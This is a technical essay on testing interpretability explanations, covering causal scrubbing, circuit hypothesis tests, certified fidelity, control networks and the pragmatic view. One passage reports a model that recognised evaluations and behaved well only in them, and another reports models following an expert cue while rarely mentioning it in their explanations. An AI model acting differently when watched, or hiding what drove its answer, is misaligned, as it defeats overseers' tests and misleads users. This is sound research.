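A false explanation can pass every test that swaps a single unit. Suppose a bit x reaches the output directly and also through two hidden units that copy it, and the output is the majority value of these three routes. The false explanation that only the direct route matters predicts that swapping either hidden unit alone never changes the output. This prediction is correct, because the other two routes still carry x.

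Causal scrubbing gives both hidden units their activations on one random input. When that input has the opposite bit, the two copies outweigh the direct route. If 0 and 1 are equally common, the network is then right half the time, no better than guessing. If the units had received their activations from two separate inputs, both would have been wrong only a quarter of the time, so the network would have been right 75% of the time. Redwood Research uses one random input for all the supposedly irrelevant components that feed a given component, because otherwise the result would depend on how finely the researcher had divided the network.

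The earlier two-unit networks show a gap in the method. In network A either unit is enough to turn the output on, and in network B only h₁ counts. With 0 and 1 equally common, causal scrubbing leaves these shares of answers correct:

| Explanation | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Only h₁ matters | 75% | 100% |
| Only h₂ matters | 75% | 50% |
| Either unit is enough | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, "either unit is enough" passes even though it is false of B, because the test only makes swaps that should leave the behaviour unchanged if the explanation is true. Under this explanation, h₂ always receives an activation from an input with the same x, so the test doesn't reveal that the output ignores h₂. An interchange intervention on h₂ alone would reveal this. Causal scrubbing therefore detects dependences that an explanation omits, but not those it wrongly includes. In the extreme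 case, an explanation that treats no two inputs as equivalent permits no swaps and always passes.

False explanations can also pass because errors cancel. Suppose a network's output is the right value plus two errors that are always equal, and each is +1 or −1 equally often. The total error is 2 or −2, so the average squared error is 4. If an explanation allows the test to draw the two errors from different inputs, they cancel half the time and the average falls to 2. The explanation can then leave out something important that raises the average by 2, bringing it back to 4, and appear to account for the network's performance perfectly.

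Redwood Research gives a related example from indirect object identification, where some heads suppress the copying of names. On prompts where copying is correct, those heads only hurt performance. An explanation that leaves them out therefore scores higher, which can mask its omission of other components that help. Redwood proposes letting an adversary add detail to the explanation wherever that changes the score most, but had not worked out how to do this when the adversary and the original explanation divide the network in incompatible ways.

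### Scores and cost

Redwood Research used the method to test an explanation of *induction* that many researchers had accepted, and the explanation did poorly. Induction is the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, for example to follow "Durs" with "ley" if "Dursley" has already occurred. The test used a two-layer language model. On a scale where 100% is the intact model's performance and 0% is its performance when the correct answers are shuffled, the explanation recovered 35%. Revising it to let information travel by more routes and let the model match three consecutive pieces of text instead of one raised this to 86%.

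These percentages are hard to interpret. In a network that checks whether brackets balance, two partial explanations recovered 88% and 84%, but combining them into a more detailed one lowered the score to 72%. A more specific explanation permits more swaps, so it has more chances to fail. Scores are therefore comparable only between equally specific explanations. One of the method's developers later admitted being confused about what the numbers meant. A low score also doesn't distinguish a false explanation from an incomplete one.

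The test can require too much computation to be practical. The algorithm follows every path from the output back to the input separately, because each path may need its own input. Testing the bracket explanation meant combining up to 51 inputs in a single run. In the worst case, the number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the explanation. With ten layers of four variables, each depending on all four in the layer below, there are 4¹⁰ paths, or about a million. The dataset may also lack suitable inputs, since the test needs other inputs that share a feature's exact value, and a detailed explanation may depend on features that occur only once.

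### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Causal scrubbing produces a score but no standard for what counts as high. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tried to set one using statistical tests. Each test starts from a *null hypothesis*, which the experimenter rejects if the data would be very unlikely if it were true.

| Test | Null hypothesis | What rejecting it means |
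|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outscore each other | The circuit doesn't match the model |
| Independence | The model's scores without the circuit are unrelated to its scores with it | The circuit leaves out relevant information |
| Minimality | Removing a given connection matters more than at least 90% of removals of a connection from a randomly added path | The circuit contains an unnecessary connection |
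| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits | The circuit is unusually faithful |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit at most 90% of the time | The circuit is unusually important |

For a good circuit, the null hypothesis should stand in the first three tests and be rejected in the last two. The researchers applied the three strict tests to six circuits. Two were compiled with Tracr, and these behaved as expected. Earlier researchers had found the other four in trained models. Of these, the induction circuit failed only the equivalence test, and a circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions passed only the minimality test. The two circuits from GPT-2 small, for indirect objects and for the task with the years, failed all three. About 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit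 and 50% in the other could be removed without making the circuit less faithful.

All four were still far better than random circuits. The two from GPT-2 small were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. A circuit that fails a strict test can therefore still be useful, but the published explanation is incomplete or includes too much.

The independence test is the most directly relevant to whether there are several mechanisms. If a second mechanism lay outside the circuit, the rest of the network would still tend to do better on the prompts where the full model does better, so the circuit should fail the test. But a circuit that omits part of a single mechanism could fail in the same way.

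A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the data fail to reject the null hypothesis, so using too few prompts makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real difference. They also found that removing either GPT-2 circuit did more harm than removing the whole model when the replacement signals came from similar prompts with key words changed. This did not happen under zero ablation, which replaces the signals with zeros. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough on its own to evaluate the circuit.

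### Certified scores for many candidates

Researchers usually watch the results as they come in, stop when these look convincing, concentrate on suspected failures and compare many explanations, rather than running a fixed number of trials on one. Each of these practices can make an ordinary confidence interval misleading. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adapts the statistics to account for them.

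The experimenter first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers, and how often each should occur. Each trial scores between 0 and 1, and the experimenter estimates the average score over that population. The method gives a new interval after every trial, and with 95% probability all the intervals, however many there are, contain the true average. The experimenter can therefore check the interval after any trial and stop when it lies above a chosen threshold.

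Weighting lets the experimenter test likely failures more often. If the sampler picks an intervention three times as often as it occurs in the stated population, each of its results counts a third as much, so the average still refers to that population. The experimenter also has to keep drawing some trials from the original population so that no single result gets too much weight.

The guarantee covers one claim chosen in advance. To test K candidates and keep a 95% chance that every interval is right, the simplest correction divides the allowed error, δ = 0.05, equally among them. If the number of trials n is fixed beforehand, an interval that extends ε on each side of the estimate requires

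$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

trials for each candidate. With ε = 0.02, that is about 4,600 trials for one candidate and 13,200 for each of a thousand. The correction is affordable because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of K. An explanation that someone invents after seeing the results needs fresh trials.

Asiaee also uses intervals that become narrower when the scores vary little. With these intervals, it took 102 trials to certify that a 13-head circuit restores at least 90% of the model's behaviour on indirect object identification, compared with 1,875 with a simpler interval. Steering trials towards failures helped less. In a case close to the threshold, the sampler that learned from past failures took a median of 3,800 trials to certify the claim, compared with 1,217 for ordinary random sampling.

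The same experiment shows why better statistics don't settle which explanation is right. Circuits of 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 heads all passed the 90% threshold, with estimates between 95.9% and 97.2%. The test restores a circuit's activations from an intact run and checks whether the behaviour returns. The smallest circuit is the three name movers, which write the answer near the end of the computation. Their restored activations already include the effects of earlier heads, so the test can't show whether those heads belong in the explanation. More trials would only make the estimate of the same score more precise.

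Asiaee describes this as the difference between estimating a quantity and identifying the right causal structure. The choice of population can matter far more than the number of trials. One compressed image classifier matched the original on 98.4% of trials when each hidden unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on only 55.9% when the chance was 50%.

### Control networks

These statistics don't show whether the same method would find an explanation where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. The standard analysis found regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The equivalent in interpretability would be running a complete analysis on a network known to lack the relevant mechanism and still getting an explanation.

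A small demonstration used a version of the language model BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing. Its activations on 300 film reviews still contained directions that correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. Correcting for the number of correlations tested would remove the correlation finding. The harder cases involve effects that are large compared with chance but not compared with a random network. For example, if guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a probe is right 65% of the time on the trained network and 64% on random networks, then the trained network's computation accounts for very little of the result.

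The remedy is to run the same analysis on control networks. If the real network outscores all B controls, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 controls are enough to get below 0.05. Each control needs its own search and its own fitted alignment map. Otherwise the real network has the advantage of a method tuned to it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several kinds of control that test different things. Randomising every weight tests whether training made any difference. Randomising one block, as Makelov and colleagues did with a single MLP, tests whether the finding depends on that block. Testing partly trained versions of the network shows whether the score rises as the network learns the task. Many of these controls require no retraining.

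Comparison with random weights is a weak check, however. The flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues failed even this comparison, but a test can pass it and still accept many false explanations of a trained network. A stricter control is a trained network that performs a similar task by another mechanism. Wu and colleagues' networks that add modulo 53 were such a control for the coset interventions. Random networks would not have revealed the weakness of those interventions, because they can't do the task.

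### An order for the tests

The following procedure combines steps that have precedents in published experiments, though no single study prescribes the combination. It begins after researchers have stated which interventions they permit and what score counts as a pass.

1. *Run the test on a control network.* If the controls score as well as the real network, the scores support none of the rivals, and comparing them is pointless until the test improves.
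2. *Merge explanations that differ only in notation.* Look for a one-to-one translation that makes all their predictions agree. Causal scrubbing does some of this automatically. It uses only the inputs that an explanation treats as equivalent, so "h₁ carries x" and "h₁ carries not x" permit the same swaps.
3. *Repeat the search.* Vary the prompts, the random seed and the order in which the search visits connections. Then test every circuit on the same new prompts with the same ablation, and discard those that fail.
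4. *Find an input or intervention on which the rivals predict different outputs.* Write down both predictions before running anything, and score only the trials where they differ.
5. *Swap parts singly and jointly.* Joint swaps miss the error in network B, while single swaps miss the one in the network that takes a majority vote. Causal scrubbing can look for omissions at this stage, and interchange interventions on single parts can look for components that don't belong.
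6. *Remove one mechanism and search again.* Leave shared early components in place, and record what each candidate contributes when the network is intact.

The steps that take less work come first, and they prevent mistakes later. Researchers who skip the second step may count one mechanism twice, and those who skip the fourth may run removal experiments on a candidate that a single well-chosen prompt would have ruled out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that if at least one explanation answers every question correctly, asking about more interventions can only shrink the set of explanations that do.

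The outcomes support different readings:

| Outcome | Reading it supports |
|---|---|
| Control networks score as well as the real one | Weak test. The number of mechanisms remains unknown |
| A translation makes the rivals agree on every possible intervention | Neither. They are one explanation in two notations |
| Circuits from repeated searches fail on new prompts | Neither so far. The search may be unstable, or a circuit may work only on some prompts |
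| One rival fails where the predictions differ, and its components can't produce the behaviour alone | Weak tests. The earlier ones accepted a false explanation |
| Each candidate works without the other, removing both destroys the behaviour, and both contribute in the intact network | Several mechanisms, all active |
| The same, but one candidate contributes nothing in the intact network | Several mechanisms, one of them a dormant backup |
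| Removing either candidate destroys the behaviour | Neither. They are probably parts of one mechanism, or depend on a shared part |
| The effects of removing the candidates add up | Neither by itself. One mechanism may be summing many contributions |
| Every rival fails, and so does an explanation that combines them | Neither. The right explanation may not be among the candidates |
| No permitted intervention separates the rivals | Undecided. The interventions can't answer the question |
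| The result changes with the replacement value | Undecided. Any conclusion holds only for the stated ablation |

Several explanations can fit one network both because the tests are weak and because the network has equivalent mechanisms. For example, three explanations may pass a first round of tests. Stricter tests may then rule out one, and removal experiments may confirm that the other two describe separate mechanisms.

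### Limits

The fifth and sixth steps become impossible to complete as the number of components grows. Even the 26 heads of the published circuit for indirect object identification form about 67 million subsets, each of which must be tested on many prompts. Testing only single components and pairs can miss redundant components. If three units each copy x and any one of them is enough, removing any two changes nothing, so an experimenter who tested every pair would conclude that none of the units mattered.

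Causal scrubbing samples from the combinations an explanation permits instead of listing every one, but a low score then doesn't show which claim was wrong. Redwood Research addressed this in the bracket network by testing different combinations of claims separately, which requires more runs.

A stronger intervention can also be less realistic. When causal scrubbing combines activations from 51 inputs, each activation may be normal for its own input, but a later component can receive a combination that no single input would produce. Its response may have little to do with how the network normally works, so a correct explanation could fail. Interventions meant to change the behaviour have the same problem. When a reader suggested adding them to causal scrubbing, one of the researchers replied that they might push the model so far from its usual activations that a correct explanation would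 fail.

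## What to do under each reading

If the tests are weak, researchers should look for tests where the rival explanations predict different results, restrict which explanations they accept, or withhold judgement. If the network contains several mechanisms, no test should rule out all but one, and researchers have to describe all of them and how they combine.

The word "or" can express either conclusion. "h₁ or h₂" is a complete description of network A, the earlier example in which either unit can produce the output. After inconclusive tests on network B, where only h₁ matters, the same phrase would mean that one unit matters but nobody yet knows which.

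*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how further testing leads to the complete description of a network like A. Under zero ablation, the circuits {h₁}, {h₂} and {h₁, h₂} all pass. But setting h₁ to 1 in the full network makes the output 1 on every input. The circuit {h₂} leaves h₁ out, so it wrongly predicts 0 when the input is 0. Setting h₂ to 1 rules out {h₁} in the same way. Only {h₁, h₂} passes these tests too, so the complete description combines the two smaller circuits.

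### What each mistake costs

If a network has several mechanisms but a researcher blames weak tests, they will keep looking for the single correct mechanism, and whichever one they choose will be arbitrary. If they choose h₁ in network A and disable it to stop the behaviour, the behaviour will continue because h₂ still produces the output. A monitor that reads only h₁ will also miss the behaviour whenever something suppresses h₁. The problem is worse when the mechanisms handle different inputs. In Mueller's example of a model that predicts country names, a monitor on the geography neuron would miss purely political prompts.

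Tests that trigger a behaviour can hide this mistake. Setting h₁ to 1 in network A always produces a 1, which looks like full control, but the output can still be 1 when h₁ is set to 0. One mechanism is enough to trigger a behaviour, so preventing it requires disabling all of them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in published work. Researchers show that intervening on some components changes a behaviour, then call those components "the" mechanism, although other pathways may also be sufficient.

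The opposite mistake is to infer several mechanisms when the tests are too weak to tell the explanations apart, which leads researchers to report false explanations as equally true. After the interventions on networks that add modulo 53, for example, they might have accepted the false coset account as one of two correct ones, and they would then have had no reason to look for the test that refutes it. Someone who believes that network B has a spare mechanism in h₂ will wrongly expect the network to keep working without h₁.

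The safer assumption depends on the purpose. An engineer who has to prevent a behaviour is safer assuming several mechanisms, because disabling both units also works in network B. Doing so also removes anything else that h₂ does. If the engineer is relying on a backup, it is safer to assume there is none until a removal experiment finds one.

### Withholding judgement

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) gives a worked example of suspending a verdict. Language models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had chosen a wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models rarely mentioned the expert when they explained their answers. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the computation that produces the explanation still uses the cue.

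In the most promising case, a direction in the model's activations predicted the cue well (R² = 0.95). Changing the activations along it also affected the explanation stage more than changing them along a random direction of matched geometry. But another direction, which Eftekharizadeh fitted by the same procedure to scrambled cue labels, reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on which option the cue named.

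The verdict was "not established", which leaves open whether the explanation depends on the cue. The failed control undermines only the evidence from that intervention at that place in the network, and the cue might act by another route. Researchers with several surviving explanations can likewise report the candidates and the control that none has yet passed.

### Preferring the sparser explanation

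A common way to break a tie is to choose the explanation with the fewest parts. This works for discarding idle parts, such as h₂ in network B.

Preferring the simpler explanation is much less convincing when the rivals describe different mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues ask whether researchers should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node. In their experiments, neither simplicity nor sparsity was enough to identify a single explanation.

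In network A, selecting for sparsity rules out {h₁, h₂}, the only complete description, and leaves {h₁} and {h₂} tied. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that any other rule that treats the two units alike must also rank {h₁} and {h₂} equally, because exchanging the units leaves the network unchanged. In the six-component network of Hadad and colleagues, selecting for sparsity favors {v₁} over {v₂, v₄}, but the network contains both mechanisms, so the result shows only which one is smaller.

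Researchers can still restrict the candidates to simple ones, as they do when they allow only linear alignment maps, provided they present the restriction as an assumption, not a finding. Simple explanations are more useful to readers, because people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting components, but they are no more likely to be true. Training sparser networks doesn't solve the problem of multiple explanations either, since sparsity correlated only weakly with uniqueness in small networks.

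### Prediction and control as the standard

On the *pragmatic view*, an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the network. Several explanations can meet that standard at once, so having more than one need not be a problem. Méloux and colleagues consider this a possible response to their own results. They note that Wu and colleagues relied partly on this view to defend distributed alignment search against the charge that it produces illusions.

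*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) makes the best case for this view. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering and now measures progress with *proxy tasks*, objective tasks chosen so that success would be evidence of progress towards the real goal.

Its main example is Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with test recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

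The researchers didn't need to know whether that direction was the model's only way of recognising a test. If the model had another, the true rate might be higher than 8%, but the original 0% would still be misleading. The result holds only if the subtraction didn't itself cause the misbehaviour, which researchers can check by subtracting an unrelated direction of the same size.

The DeepMind team also used a proxy task to test sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that are mostly inactive. It expected classifiers built on them to generalise better to unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team says that by improving the autoencoders' technical scores, it had learned little about whether the method worked.

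Joshi and colleagues identify where the pragmatic view fails. Success on a proxy task supports conclusions about new conditions only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail under those conditions. They cite model edits that stop working when someone paraphrases the prompt. The tests of the earlier network have the same problem because its two inputs always agreed.

The pragmatic standard can account for changes that researchers anticipate if they include unfamiliar data in the proxy task, as the DeepMind team did. I think the standard is adequate when researchers can test the intended use directly, but not when people will rely on the explanation in conditions that nobody can reproduce beforehand.

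How much ambiguity researchers need to resolve also depends on how they will use the explanation. Joshi and colleagues propose that a linear classifier only requires identifying the representation up to an invertible linear change of coordinates and a shift, because neither affects whether a flat boundary can separate two classes. Steering a model requires identifying the group of coordinates that represents a concept, but not the role of each one. Editing a piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual coordinates.

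*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that researchers may identify a mechanism and confirm its causal role without being able to control the behaviour reliably. An explanation's usefulness therefore needs to be tested separately from its truth.

### When two explanations count as one

Before deciding what to do about several explanations, researchers need to know whether they really differ. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, by Sun and Toneva, defines equivalence through *implementations*. A network implements an interpretation if the interpretation describes it, within an allowed error, under some permitted alignment map. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations, and approximately equivalent if the two sets are close:

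$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1,A_2)=d_H\big(\Pi_1^{-1}(A_1),\,\Pi_2^{-1}(A_2)\big)<\varepsilon$$

Here Π₁⁻¹(A₁) is the set of implementations of interpretation A₁. The Hausdorff distance, d_H, is the largest distance from any implementation of either interpretation to the nearest implementation of the other. "h₁ carries x" and "h₁ carries not x" have the same implementations, so they count as one explanation.

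Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva relate this distance to one that researchers can measure. Let d_repr be the error when a linear map predicts one network's activations from the other's, in both directions. Grouping some of their terms, the main results are

$$\frac{d_{\text{repr}}-s}{L+1}\;\le\; d_{\text{interp}}\;\le\;\kappa_1+\kappa_2+d_{\text{repr}}+s+2\omega$$

- κ₁ and κ₂ are the largest distances between two implementations of the same interpretation.
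- s allows for differences between the networks' outputs and for imperfect linear relations between their layers and outputs.
- L limits how sharply the activations can respond to a change in the circuit.
- ω is the error from comparing activations instead of whole circuits.

If the activations differ greatly, the lower bound shows that the interpretations are not equivalent. Similar activations show equivalence only if κ₁ and κ₂ are small, which requires fairly specific interpretations. A vague interpretation, or an unrestricted alignment map of the kind Sutter and colleagues studied, allows so many networks that the upper bound is useless.

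In their practical test, Sun and Toneva make variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit. They then check whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. The score is 0 if they always are and 1 if the comparison does not distinguish the two networks.

They tested this on six hand-designed algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 networks for each algorithm. Scores averaged 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the list, and 0.01 between those four and the two that count. They also tested it on indirect object identification, for which earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits. Scores there averaged 0.13 between the two families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

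However, the underlying distance compares activations on ordinary inputs. Networks A and B have identical activations on every input, so the distance between them is 0, although only A uses h₂. The measure can help researchers decide whether an explanation of one model applies to another, but it can't distinguish a second mechanism from a copy that the network doesn't use.

### Disclosing the assumptions

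Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want authors to state what has to be true for their evidence to single out a mechanism, a practice borrowed from econometrics. Authors should state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and what strategy supports it, then list their assumptions in a numbered section. They should test each core assumption, show how the conclusions change without it, or say what finding would count against it. They should also discuss what follows if the key assumptions fail.

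The explanation of the indirect object circuit assumes that the circuit includes every pathway that contributes to the behaviour, which would be false if a second mechanism existed outside it. It also assumes that patching doesn't open dormant pathways. If patching does open them, a false explanation can pass the test. Listing these assumptions separately helps readers see which experiments would support each reading.

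Lin and Liu checked how often published papers do this:

| | Audit of 10 papers | Audit of 30 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Coders | One | Two |
| Material | Abstracts and main text | Titles, abstracts and publication details |
| Papers with a section on these assumptions | 0 | 0 |
| Papers that offer a test score in place of the assumptions | 5 fully, 3 partly | 19 or 26, depending on how disagreements are resolved |

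Of the ten papers in the smaller audit, only two, by Makelov et al. and Canby et al., clearly separated a good score from the assumptions behind it, and both were studying how such scores can mislead. None of the ten included what Lin and Liu count as a test that could falsify an assumption, though three partly examined how sensitive their conclusions were.

These audits show that the omission exists, but they don't reliably show how common it is. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately. The coders behind the result of 0 out of 30 read only abstracts, so they could not see whether the main text had a section on assumptions. Their agreement on whether papers disclosed assumptions was also low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26.

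The coding also seems harsh on Wang and colleagues. The smaller audit lists them as having no falsification test, but their completeness test showed that the circuit left out something the model uses.

Joshi and colleagues found a related problem in a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. Roughly half the claims could be read more strongly than the evidence supported. They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

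One objection to the proposal is that authors would paste in standard paragraphs. Lin and Liu accept the risk and ask reviewers to check whether the assumptions are specific and whether anything could count against them. Even a good list of assumptions doesn't show that they hold, so it has to accompany the experiments.

### Acting before the question is settled

Some steps make sense whether the explanations are equivalent or the tests are weak. Researchers can follow the ordered procedure without knowing which is true, because more discriminating tests either rule out a false explanation or show that the remaining ones are equivalent. They can also merge explanations that differ only in notation, state their assumptions, and report every remaining explanation without claiming that one is right or that all are. The pragmatic standard is also sound for uses they can test directly. Choosing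 the sparsest remaining explanation is not a safe default, since it can discard a real mechanism or keep a false explanation.

When a decision can't wait, researchers can rely on the predictions that all the surviving explanations share. Suppose they know that an unwanted behaviour comes from unit h₁, unit h₂ or both, but not which. Every candidate explanation predicts that disabling both units will stop the behaviour, but the candidates differ on whether disabling h₁ alone will. The researchers should disable both, then check on new inputs that the behaviour has gone and that other abilities remain. If the behaviour persists, the correct explanation was not among the candidates.
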